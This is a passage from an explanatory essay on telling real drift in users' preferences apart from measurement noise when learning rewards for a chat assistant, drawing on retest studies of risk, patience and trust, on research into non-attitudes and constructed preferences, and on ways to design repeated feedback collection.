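A retest correlation of 0.3 would be a sign that people's self-descriptions had changed a great deal, but on a typical task it would be higher than expected even if nothing had changed. Developers therefore need to know a measure's reliability before they treat a low retest correlation as evidence of drift.

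Low reliability also makes drift harder to detect. A researcher who already knows the reliability needs around 140 people with self-descriptions, or around 1,400 with tasks, to tell a stability of 0.8 from perfect stability at about two standard errors. Averaging five sittings of a task would raise its reliability to 0.63, about the same as a single self-description, if the errors were independent.

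Measurement error could explain most of the apparent difference in stability between people's descriptions of themselves and their choices between lotteries. An earlier review, *Risk Preference* (Mata, Frey and colleagues, 2018), found that answers five years apart correlated at around 0.5 for self-descriptions and around 0.2 for lottery choices. Dividing each figure by the matching reliability from Bagaïni and colleagues gives a stability of about 0.8 in both cases. The result for lotteries is very rough, because the review reports considerable uncertainty around the 0.2, and a true value of 0.1 would halve the stability.

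### Patience, trust and generosity

Meier and Sprenger studied patience at a free tax-preparation center in Boston in 2007 and 2008. Visitors made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller amount, from $14 to $49, sooner. One visitor in ten, picked at random, was paid for one of the choices. Across 1,446 usable sets of answers, visitors as a group were equally patient in both years. Individuals were less consistent. The 203 people who gave usable answers both times made the same choice 73 percent of the time, and the correlation between years was 0.46.

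To judge whether 0.46 is low, Meier and Sprenger simulated people who answered twice with fixed preferences and some random error. With the error they estimated from their own data, the simulated answers correlated at only 0.09. With less error, closer to what earlier experiments had found, the correlation was 0.45, so the real figure is compatible with no drift. But the simulation is a crude benchmark. It gave everyone the same preferences, although 23 percent of the real sample never chose a later payment and 16 percent never chose a sooner one. Even with the lower error, more than 99 percent of the simulated people contradicted themselves within a list of choices, compared with only 14 percent of real participants.

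The tax records give another reason to suspect error. Income had risen or fallen by at least 30 percent for 89 of the 203 people. Yet income, unemployment, family size, tax refunds and changes in these, along with age and other personal details, explained at most 8 percent of the variation in how measured patience changed. Some people's patience may still have changed for reasons that don't appear in a tax return.

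Retest results for other groups vary widely. Chuang and Schechter reviewed the studies available in 2015 and, among those with at least 100 people, found correlations of 0.13 to 0.55 for risk and 0.09 to 0.68 for patience. Only one study of social preferences was that large, and it found correlations of 0.12 to 0.28. They saw no obvious relationship between the correlations and the time between tests, which is what one would expect if most of the inconsistency were error. They also warn that researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish, so the true figures may be lower. Wölbert and Riedl's *Measuring time and risk preferences* (2013), one of the more favorable studies, reported high reliability and remarkable stability in retests of 53 Dutch students over five to ten weeks, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.68 for risk and 0.61 to 0.68 for patience.

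Chuang and Schechter's own data come from villages in Paraguay, where researchers returned several times between 2002 and 2010:

| Measure | Years | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of villagers the person trusts (survey) | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.53 |
| Same question | 2007 and 2010 | 119 | 0.25 |
| Same question | 2002 and 2007 | 123 | 0.14 |
| Same question | 2002 and 2010 | 39 | 0.44 |
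| Patience (hypothetical choices) | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | 0.43 |
| Risk taking (hypothetical gambles) | 2007 and 2009 | 49 | −0.06 |
| Money given to an anonymous household | 2007 and 2009 | 41 | −0.11 |

People's answers about trust did not become steadily less similar as the time between surveys grew. The eight-year correlation was the second highest, but it should have been the lowest if recent experiences had been changing how much people trusted their neighbors. Chuang and Schechter take this as a sign that most of the variation is measurement error. Among the 39 people who answered in 2002, 2007 and 2010, they found no significant difference between intervals, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a group that small.

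The risk question failed as a measure. In 2007, 19 percent of respondents preferred a certain 50,000 guaraníes to a coin toss that paid either 50,000 or 100,000, even after a second explanation. In 2009, 27 percent did. Nobody who understood the offer should choose that way, and Chuang and Schechter point out that others who misunderstood it probably picked the better option by luck. With 49 people, the 95 percent interval around the correlation of −0.06 runs from about −0.34 to 0.23. If the question had a reliability of 0.2, perfectly stable preferences would produce an expected correlation of 0.2, which is within that interval.

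### When two measures of the same preference disagree

Different measures of the same preference can correlate only weakly, even when people complete them on the same occasion. Across 65,432 comparisons of such measures, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average correlation of 0.17. Self-descriptions correlated most strongly with one another, at 0.41. Behavioral tasks correlated at 0.20 with other tasks, 0.15 with self-descriptions and 0.02 with reports of how often people took risks.

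Error explains part of this. With reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.25, a self-description and a task could correlate at most 0.39 (the square root of 0.61 × 0.25), even if both measured the same thing. But the observed correlation of 0.15 is well below that limit, and Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability accounted for less than 1 percent of the differences in how well measures agreed. Whether the two measures covered the same subject and whether they were of the same kind mattered much more. Noise could account for more of the disagreement among tasks, whose average correlation of 0.20 is not far below the 0.25 limit set by their reliability.

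In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) found the same gap between tasks and self-descriptions. They gave 39 measures to 1,507 young adults in Basel and Berlin in a daylong session. The average correlation between tasks and self-descriptions was 0.06, and the order of participants ranked by their results across all the tasks looked almost random. By contrast, a general factor that combined many self-descriptions was related to real activities such as smoking, and it was highly stable in the 109 people who returned after six months.

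In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) gave 1,601 members of a Dutch pension fund three tests of risk aversion within one short survey. Two of them, which asked people to choose between safer and riskier pensions, correlated at 0.46. The third, which asked people to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment, correlated at 0.01 with each of the others. Goossens and colleagues reproduced this level of inconsistency in a simulation where half of the answers to each test were random, though members typically said they were fairly sure of their answers. Random answering may not be the whole explanation, because both payments in the third test were certain, so it may have measured something other than attitudes to risk.

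Users' preferences can seem to change in the week a developer replaces star ratings with comparisons. The two kinds of feedback may never have agreed, so the developer should collect both for a while before treating the difference as a real change in preferences.

### Age, crises and other shocks

Retest correlations don't reveal a change that everyone shares. If every user's liking for long answers fell by two points, the users' ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Mata and colleagues compare this to intelligence, where people keep their rank within their age group for decades even though reasoning and memory decline with age in nearly everyone. To detect such a change, a developer also needs to track the average.

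Using a representative German survey, Schurer (2015) found in *Lifecycle patterns in the socioeconomic gradient of risk preferences* that willingness to take risks falls by half a standard deviation between late adolescence and age 45. After that it keeps falling among the most disadvantaged people and levels off among the rest, and the gap between them reaches half a standard deviation by 65. The drop before 45 averages about 0.02 standard deviations a year. With a reliability of 0.61, the typical error in a single answer is 0.62 standard deviations, more than 30 times the average yearly change.

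Sudden events might change people's preferences faster. In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) concludes that risk preferences are persistent but less stable than standard economics assumes. She proposes treating each person's preference as a distribution with a mostly stable mean. Age, economic crises and natural disasters can change it, and so can temporary states such as stress or strong emotion.

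The direction of these effects is much less certain. For natural disasters, Chuang and Schechter list five papers that found people less willing to take risks afterward, six that found them more willing, and others that found no consistent effect. In a student thesis, Baumann (2016) gathered 58 studies of various shocks. About half found that people took fewer risks afterward and a quarter found that they took more. In Paraguay, Chuang and Schechter found no systematic effect of lost income, theft or illness on people's choices, except that households with more illness tended to give less away.

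Some of the contradictions may be real, since a flood and a civil war may affect people differently. But researchers usually have no measurements from before a disaster and no good comparison group. Noisy measures also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose a disaster lowers people's true willingness to take risks by half a standard deviation. On a task with a reliability of 0.25, the drop would appear as only a quarter of a standard deviation, and a study would need about 250 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With self-descriptions, about 100 in each group would be enough.

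Randomized experiments are more convincing. Chuang and Schechter cite one in which raising people's cortisol, a stress hormone, made them more averse to risk. In another, Nepali women who were offered a savings account became more patient and more willing to take risks. The account also changed their finances, so Stigler and Becker could still argue that the women's tastes had stayed the same.

### From risk surveys to an assistant's users

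The engineer can use these figures to choose a rough starting value for Q. Self-described risk taking has a reliability of 0.61 and a five-year retest correlation of about 0.5. If the variance of answers between people is 1, error accounts for 0.39 of it. The variance of the real change over five years is 2 × (0.61 − 0.50), or 0.22, which is 0.56 times the error variance. Spreading that ratio evenly over 260 weeks gives a q of about 0.002 a week, compared with 0.07 in the running example.

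For the user with R = 1.4, a q of 0.002 means a Q of 0.003. The user's liking for long answers would then typically move by 0.4 points in a year, compared with 2.3 points if Q is 0.1. The long-run gain would be about 0.05 instead of 0.23. After the three low ratings, the estimate would be 7.08, almost the same as the plain average of all eleven ratings. If liking for long answers were as stable as attitudes to risk, the assistant should hardly react to those three ratings.

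Preferences about a chat assistant's answers may well be less stable than willingness to take risks, which is a broad disposition. The answer length someone wants, for example, may depend on what they are working on that month. Even within risk taking, reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.91 and measures of the same preference barely agreed, so there is little reason to expect the numbers to carry over to something as different as a chat assistant.

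The surveys also miss short-lived changes. If people are surveyed a year apart, the effect of a bad fortnight looks the same as a careless answer, and the model counts both as error. An assistant that receives ratings every week could track the change during that fortnight, so a q based on yearly surveys is probably too low for it. Reliability also depends on how much people differ. If nearly all users like long answers equally well, their ratings will have low reliability even if each user rates carefully. A developer should therefore estimate Q and R from the users' own feedback as soon as there is enough of it, rather than use a reliability measured in another population.

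Meier and Sprenger's participants changed 27 percent of their choices after a year, but a large share of those reversals could be noise that would have appeared even if participants had been asked again the same day. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, people reversed up to a fifth of their repeated choices within two weeks. The tasks are too different to estimate the real change by subtracting one figure from the other.

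Until there is enough feedback, the engineer can choose a q between 0.002 and 0.07. If the learner assumes one of these values and the other is true, the error variance is about three times the best possible. If it assumes 0.012, the error variance is 40 to 50 percent above the best possible, whichever value is true.

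## Why the same person answers the same question differently

Measurement noise averages out if it consists of independent errors, such as misreadings and misclicks. But people also vary their answers on purpose, make up preferences on the spot, or answer questions they have no view on, and averaging doesn't always remove the resulting variation.

### Reversals within one session

People reverse many of their choices even within an hour. In *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024) showed people 50 pairs of gambles four times in one session and paid them for one of their choices. They excluded 11 people who seemed to choose at random and three pairs in which one gamble was obviously better. Among the remaining 155 people, two answers to the same pair matched only 80.7 percent of the time.

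The error rate is lower than the reversal rate, because one slip is enough to make two answers disagree. If someone picks the option they prefer with probability p each time, the answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A reversal rate of 19 percent corresponds to a p of 0.89, or about one slip in nine choices. The same rate could also arise if people never reverse on half the questions and reverse 39 percent of the time on the rest. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a 39 percent reversal rate for the user who picks the long answer with probability 0.73, even if that user's preference doesn't change.

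Spicer and colleagues found fewer matching answers when the repeats of a question were further apart, so some of the inconsistency did not behave like independent error. In their fitted model, each extra round of 50 choices between repeats lowered the chance of a match by roughly three percentage points. Repeating the gambles in the same order made no difference, so the preceding questions were probably not the cause.

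With practice, people also became more consistent and increasingly picked the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. They didn't choose the gamble with the higher expected value more often. A developer who takes rising consistency as a sign that a rater is improving may therefore be rewarding a shortcut.

Comparisons of chatbot responses seem to be at least as noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They preferred the same response in 68 percent of 75 comparisons, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent. People were less consistent when they had first called one response only "slightly better", so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" judgments. This reduces noise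 but also discards the close comparisons, where a small drift in preference would first change someone's answer.

When people change their answer to a repeated question, economists have often attributed the change to error. They assume that each person has a stable ranking of the options but sometimes fails to follow it. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people the same 100 questions on two separate occasions, each a choice between two gambles, and fitted competing theories of choice to the answers, with an error term to allow for such mistakes.

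### Variation on purpose

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people reverse their choices deliberately. They had 80 students choose between lotteries that paid tokens worth five cents each. In one question, the first lottery had a 75% chance of paying 38 tokens and a 25% chance of paying 77, and the second had an even chance of paying 16 or 94.

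Agranov and Ortoleva first asked students each question three times, with other questions in between, without telling them about the repeats. Ninety percent changed their answer to at least one question. Later, the researchers announced that each question would appear three times in a row, and 71 percent still gave different answers to at least one. Of these students, 79 percent said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. In the first part, 29 percent had also paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin flip decide for them. The researchers paid for only one randomly drawn round, so the students had no portfolio of winnings to balance.

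Nearly all of the variation came from questions in which neither lottery was clearly better. In the example above, the expected payoffs differ by 7.25 tokens, and 39 percent of students varied their answer across the spaced repeats. In another question, the students chose between 17 tokens for certain and an even chance of 17 or 18. The expected payoffs differ by half a token, but only 6 percent varied their answer, because the second option can't be worse. Differences in expected utility, which allow for each student's attitude to risk, did not explain the pattern either.

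This is a problem for the Bradley–Terry model, in which noise depends only on the difference in reward. Agranov and Ortoleva's results and the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues suggest that noise also depends on how hard the options are to compare. A developer who assumes the same noise for every question will overestimate it for easy questions and underestimate it for hard ones.

It is less certain that the students varied their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes tastes stay fixed between back-to-back repeats, so tastes that fluctuate from one minute to the next could produce the same answers. Announcing the three repeats may also have suggested to students that they should vary their answers. Agranov and Ortoleva's *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022) surveys evidence that people also like to randomize in choices about patience,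 sharing and strategic games, and that those who do so in one area tend to do so in others. But in an experiment that Adeney designed to separate the main explanations for mixing options (*Motivating Mixtures*), random choice accounted for most of the mixing and deliberate motives for only a small share.

Suppose a user picks the long answer twice and the short one once. The Bradley–Terry model fits a reward difference of 0.69 in favor of long answers, and an assistant trained to maximize that reward will always write long ones. This is the right behavior if the short choice was a mistake, but not if the user wanted some variety.

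### Preferences made up on the spot

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people can express opposite preferences depending on how they have to answer. When people must choose between a 90 percent chance of $10 and a 10 percent chance of $90, many choose the first, but they name a higher price for the second when asked what each is worth. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tested whether income effects or hypothetical stakes explained these "preference reversals", but the reversals persisted when they controlled for both.

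Loomes and Pogrebna, in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (2017), describe the gap between people's prices and their choices as systematic, whereas slips should cause reversals in both directions. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking of the options stored in their heads, and instead build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations seem relevant at that moment. A request for a price draws their attention to the $90, while a choice draws it to the chance of winning nothing.

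In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as wine and chocolates for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits named higher prices. Their prices still made sense relative to one another, since almost everyone offered more for the better of two wines. Replications by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis in 2012, and by Maniadis, Tufano and List in 2014, found much weaker effects of arbitrary numbers, so anchoring may matter less than the original experiments suggested.

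If preferences are constructed in this way, asking the same question many times does not remove the influence of its wording. Suppose each wording adds its own constant error to a user's ratings, and these errors have variance C across wordings. If the user gives n ratings, spread evenly over m wordings, the error variance of the average is

C/m + R/n

With R at 1.4 and C at 0.5, eight ratings under one wording give an error variance of 0.68. Spreading those eight ratings over four wordings lowers it to 0.30, while adding a hundred ratings under the original wording lowers it only to 0.51. Consistent answers are weaker evidence of a real preference than they seem, because a user who sees the same wording every week can be wrong in the same direction each time.

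### No opinion, or a noisy one?

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in 1964 that many survey answers express no opinion. He used a survey that asked the same Americans about the same political issues in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in different years were only weakly correlated. For a question about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the correlation was about as low over two years as over four. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been lower. Converse concluded that a minority had a firm opinion and the rest were answering more or less at random. He called these answers "non-attitudes".

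Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that the same surveys were compatible with nearly everyone having a stable opinion. His argument uses the relationship from the risk surveys, in which a retest correlation equals reliability times stability. If change in each interval is independent of earlier change, three rounds of a survey are enough to solve for both:

reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second rounds, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.3, the reliability is 0.3 and the stability is 1, so opinions did not change and the inconsistency was all measurement error. Achen applied this kind of correction and found that political attitudes were highly stable. He also found that the amount of error had little to do with people's education or interest in politics, and he attributed the error to vague questions.

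Three rounds of answers cannot settle this dispute. Suppose opinion is evenly split on a yes-or-no question. In Converse's account, 30 percent of people always give the same answer and 70 percent answer at random, with even odds. In Achen's, everyone has a fixed opinion and expresses it correctly 77 percent of the time. Both accounts give a correlation of 0.3 between any two rounds, and in both, 47.5 percent of people give the same answer all three times. Their predictions differ only with more rounds. After ten, about 30 percent of people would have given the same answer every time in Converse's account, but only 8 percent in Achen's. In practice, when rounds are close together, people's memory of their earlier answers can also affect their later ones.

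A reward learner should distinguish users who have a preference but report it noisily from users who have none. If Achen is right about a user, each rating contains a little information, and the average of many will be accurate. If Converse is right, the average converges on the midpoint of the scale or on a habit such as always clicking 7, and the filter assigns high confidence to a preference that doesn't exist. The harm is small for answer length, since a user without a preference won't mind either way, but it is larger when a developer uses the ratings to decide what an assistant should refuse to do.

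### Careless answers that look like a taste

Even pure carelessness can shift an average. Researchers often measure attitudes to risk with a list of choices between a fixed gamble and an increasing sure payment. In one such list, the gamble is an even chance of $300 or nothing, and the sure payment rises by $10 per row, from $0 to $190 over 20 rows. Someone who cares only about the expected payoff takes the gamble in the first 15 rows, until the sure payment reaches $150. Someone who answers at random takes it in about ten rows and therefore looks risk averse.

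Occasional carelessness shifts the count in proportion to how often it happens. If a person with no aversion to risk answers at random in a fraction e of the rows, they take the gamble about 15 − 5e times. When e rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the count falls from 14 to 12, as if the gamble had become worth $20 less to them, even though their taste hasn't changed. Asking more questions of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

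Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, argue that random errors in people's answers explain conflicting findings about whether more intelligent people take more risks. They pooled 62 correlations from 30 studies with 18,422 participants. Of these, 36 came from tasks that make random answers look risk averse, 14 from tasks that make them look risk seeking, and 10 from balanced tasks. They found no credible link overall between cognitive ability and risk aversion, but people with lower ability did appear more risk averse in tasks that make random answers look risk averse, with an average correlation of −0.10.

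Tasks with the opposite bias, which make random answers look risk seeking, should produce a positive correlation. The average in those tasks was only 0.01, about the same as the 0.02 in balanced tasks, so the pooled averages support only half of the prediction. The meta-analysis also describes better evidence, an earlier experiment by Andersson and colleagues in which the same people completed two lists with opposite biases. Those with lower cognitive ability answered at random more often, and they looked risk averse on one list and risk seeking on the other.

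Random answers similarly bias average ratings toward the middle of the scale. Suppose a user's liking for long answers is always 8, but a fifth of their ratings are random numbers from 1 to 10. Random ratings average 5.5, so the overall average is 7.5, as in the first eight weeks of the running example. If the random share rises to four-fifths, the average falls to 6, as in the last three weeks. A learner would wrongly infer that the user likes long answers less. The spread of the ratings can help distinguish random answers from a real change, because random answers scatter across the whole scale. The user's last three ratings are close together, but three are too few to rule out carelessness.

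### Inconsistent ratings in two AI datasets

Little of this research used feedback on AI systems. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for the same problems in two public datasets and concluded that many annotations do not reflect genuine preferences. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets used scales of about 100 points. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

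Neither figure is a true reversal rate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM involved identical responses. In the others, people rated different responses, almost always to the same prompt, and may have had good reason to score them differently. A robustness check in the appendix uses the same similarity threshold on 43,933 pairs and puts the rate at 55 percent. The paper doesn't explain why the two rates differ. It also reports an average gap of 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with the lower rate. If four-fifths of the gaps were under 15 points, the rest would have to average almost 59.

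The 673 pairs of ratings in PluriHarms come from seven pairs of prompts. In four of these, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, they expected people to object more to a request for pupils' personal details than to a question about how a school records grades. By the appendix's classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" rating pairs had a large gap in the expected direction. For the three prompt pairs the researchers considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 percent.

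Ordinary measurement error could produce rates like these. The typical error of 1.2 points in the running example corresponds to 12 points on a 100-point scale. With errors of that size, more than a third of repeated ratings would differ by at least 15 points even if the preference never changed.

The best evidence that wording matters comes from comparing two of the equivalent pairs. One pair asks in two ways how to find weaknesses in an app. For 22 percent of people, the ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points, but the differences canceled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. The other pair asks in two ways how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share of people (24 percent) gave very different ratings, but the averages were 80 and 65. Unless people saw a real difference between the two requests, this 15-point gap is a shared error that more ratings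 can't remove.

### The 44 repeated ratings

To find out what the inconsistencies meant, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated an identical response from the same model to an identical prompt, with scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
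| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that no one who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

A coder sorted each case by judgment, considering the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores, whether different standards might conflict, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. The paper reports no measure of agreement between coders. It acknowledges that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical ratings.

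All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were classified as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues cite as evidence for their categories. But a coder treated generic content as one sign of a non-attitude, so the coding method partly produced this pattern. The scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting could also come from someone dragging a slider without looking.

With 44 cases, the share of non-attitudes could plausibly range from 42 to 71 percent, even if every classification is correct. The uncertainty is larger if some people contributed several cases, as the person who rated the greeting three times may have. Because the researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, the figure does not show how common non-attitudes are among all annotations.

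The scheme's biggest gap for detecting drift is that it has no category for a real change of mind. Someone who found a neutral reply about Kanye West sensible in one session and evasive in a later one may have changed their view of how chatbots should handle such questions. This would still count as a constructed preference under the scheme, and none of the five criteria covers the time between ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency over time as a sign of a genuine preference and recommend excluding or down-weighting non-attitudes. A developer who applied this rule could discard the ratings that showed a user's tastes had really changed.

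### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently for this result. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings.

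This measure doesn't involve repeated questions, so it can score careful raters as inconsistent. Someone who gives every privacy prompt a 70 gets a lower inconsistency score than someone who distinguishes between a harmless question about school records and an invasive one, even if the second person would repeat every rating exactly. Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness, but permissive annotators may instead be drawing finer distinctions.

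The appendix also makes the 18.6 percent hard to interpret. In simulated panels of five annotators, the majority verdict flipped for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The appendix doesn't derive 18.6 percent from these counts or compare them with the effect of removing half of the annotators at random, which would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves the resulting reward model.

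### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to several objections, including that people were just not paying attention. They answer that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Inattention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though someone who passes an attention check can still be careless about a greeting.

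Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets and existing methods already work well. The reply is that some errors depend systematically on how the question is asked, and the reactor prompts support this. But Ghafouri and colleagues concede that they don't know how common such errors are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models. They also agree that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

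Critics could also say that a more flexible noise model, with separate parameters for each annotator and question, would solve the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that a single noise scale would hide an important difference between non-attitudes, which contain no information about what someone values, and constructed preferences, which contain some as long as the wording stays the same. They accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference worth training on.

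This reply is right about a model with one R for everything, but a model could include a separate term for each wording and a probability that the person has no opinion. Ordinary feedback can't determine these terms, though. If each user rates each answer once, under one wording, a slip, a wording effect and a missing opinion all look the same. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's questions would be enough to identify the least reliable annotators, and that detecting wording effects would also require rephrased questions.

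## Collecting feedback that can separate change from noise

Developers usually collect each judgment only once. Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items and time records needed to compare a person's earlier and later answers. Developers can learn something about Q and R from a long record of ordinary feedback, but they can measure both more directly by repeating questions. They have to plan the repeats in advance, because they can't go back and ask a question they missed.

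### Setting up the collection

The easiest step is to store a timestamp with every answer, along with the version of the rating form and of the model that wrote the response. Developers can then calculate the time between any two answers and check whether a shift in ratings began on the day the form changed. They can rarely reconstruct this information later.

Each answer also needs an identifier for the person who gave it. If half the annotators in a pool like long responses and half like short ones, and many of the first group leave, the pooled votes swing toward short responses although nobody has changed their mind. With identifiers, the developer can compare each person's answers only with their own earlier ones. The main drawback is privacy, because months of one person's judgments are personal data that the developer has to protect. An identifier is also tied to an account, so two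 people who share an account may look like a single inconsistent user.

The developer can then repeat some items, both within a session and after days or weeks. Preferences have little time to change within a session, so those repeats mostly measure R, while later repeats contain the same noise plus any drift. A repeat should look like a new item, with the earlier answer hidden and many other items in between. Each repeat takes the place of a new comparison. Someone who makes 20 comparisons a week, one of them a repeat, uses 5 percent of their labels on repeats and produces about 50 pairs of answers a year. The calculations below need hundreds of pairs, so the developer will usually have to pool answers from multiple users.

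When comparing two responses, some people favor whichever appears on the left. Suppose a user has no preference between the responses but picks the left one 62 percent of the time. This user will pick the same response again 53 percent of the time if a repeat keeps the original order, and 47 percent of the time if it swaps the order. The developer should therefore swap the order in half of the repeats at every interval, and can compare the halves to measure this habit. This takes no extra judgments, but each half contains fewer pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, randomizes the order in every comparison.

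*LLMAdBench* also lets people declare a tie. Without that option, a user who has no preference has to pick one anyway, and about half of their repeated choices will disagree. When people had the option in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they rated the two responses "about the same" in 148 of the 821 judgments that passed the quality checks. However, the basic Bradley–Terry formula has no place for ties, so the developer must extend it or discard the ties. A tired annotator can also choose "no preference" to avoid thinking. It is best to offer the option from the beginning, since adding it later changes the question.

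Finally, the developer can keep an anchor set, a few dozen items that never change and everyone sees at a steady rate. If average ratings fall by half a point in June but the anchor ratings stay level, people are probably judging as before and the new responses are worse. If the anchor ratings fall too, the way people judge, the form or the mix of people has changed, and the identifiers and version numbers help show which. The developer learns nothing about new responses from rating anchors, and people eventually recognize them. An anchor response that impressed people in January may also seem poor in December because they have become used to a better model.

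Agreement within a large pool of judgments can't replace asking the same people the same questions again. *LLMAdBench* randomly split its data in half many times, estimated people's preferences from each half, and found a split-half reliability of about 0.97. This shows that the average is reproducible, but individuals could still reverse many of their answers from day to day without lowering the figure much, if enough people took part. The figure also wouldn't reveal a shift in everyone's preferences between March and June, because the shift would affect both halves equally.

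### Repeats at different intervals

With repeats in hand, the developer can estimate Q and R from the local-level model's formula for two ratings k days apart, in which the errors contribute 2R and the drift contributes kQ:

mean squared difference = 2R + kQ

Two intervals are enough to solve for R and Q. If the mean squared difference is 2.0 for ratings on the same day, then R is 1.0. If it is 2.6 for ratings 30 days apart, drift has added 0.6, so Q is 0.02 per day.

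These estimates need many pairs to be precise. If the differences are normally distributed, the standard error of their mean square is the mean square times √(2/n), where n is the number of pairs. With 200 independent pairs at each interval, the standard errors are 0.20 and 0.26. The gap of 0.6 is about 1.8 times its own standard error, and the 95 percent confidence interval for Q runs from just below zero to 0.041. With 800 pairs at each interval, the gap is about 3.7 times its standard error, and the confidence interval is 0.009 to 0.031.

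Waiting longer can reduce the number of pairs needed to detect drift. At the same rate of drift, the mean squared difference after 120 days would be 4.4. With only 200 pairs at each interval, that would differ from the same-day figure by about five standard errors.

The pairs also have to be independent. Suppose one user rates 200 long answers on March 1 and the same answers on March 31. The rating errors mostly average out, but all 200 pairs reflect the same single change in how much the user likes long answers. The developer can estimate that change well but learns very little about how much the user's preference typically changes in a month. To estimate Q, the developer needs many users or many separate months.

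Two intervals can't reveal whether the model itself is right. For example, a user in a bad mood may rate everything lower for a day. This error is the same in both ratings on that day, so it cancels out of the same-day difference, but it shows up in full when the ratings are from different days. Moods with a variance of 0.3 and slips with a variance of 1.0 would produce the figures above, 2.0 and 2.6, without any drift. Repeats at other intervals would tell the two explanations apart:

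| Days between ratings | Drift of 0.02 a day | No drift, moods that last a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.60 |
| 7 | 2.14 | 2.60 |
| 30 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| 90 | 3.80 | 2.60 |

A developer who has only the 0-day and 30-day figures should therefore add repeats after a day or a week and after about three months. If the mean squared difference rises quickly and then levels off, the extra variation is temporary and belongs mostly in R. Drift would instead produce a steady rise.

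### Counting reversed choices

For comparisons, the developer can count how often people reverse their choice. If someone picks response A with probability p on one day and p′ on another, the chance that the two choices disagree is

p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p)

The chance of a reversal on a single day is 2p(1 − p), as in the previous section. The average of the same-day reversal rates on the two dates measures the noise. Subtracting it from the reversal rate between the dates leaves exactly (p − p′)², so the excess is the mean squared change in the choice probability.

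Developers need to measure the same-day reversal rate on both dates. For example, users might prefer long answers by a margin of 1 at first and 2 a month later, so that their probability of picking the long answer rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Their same-day reversal rate then falls from 39 percent to 21 percent, and the reversal rate between the two dates is 32 percent. A developer who compared that 32 percent only with the initial 39 percent would see fewer reversals after a month than within a day and conclude that nothing had changed. The average of the two same-day rates is 30 percent, so the excess is about 2 percentage points. The square root of that excess, 0.15, is the change in probability.

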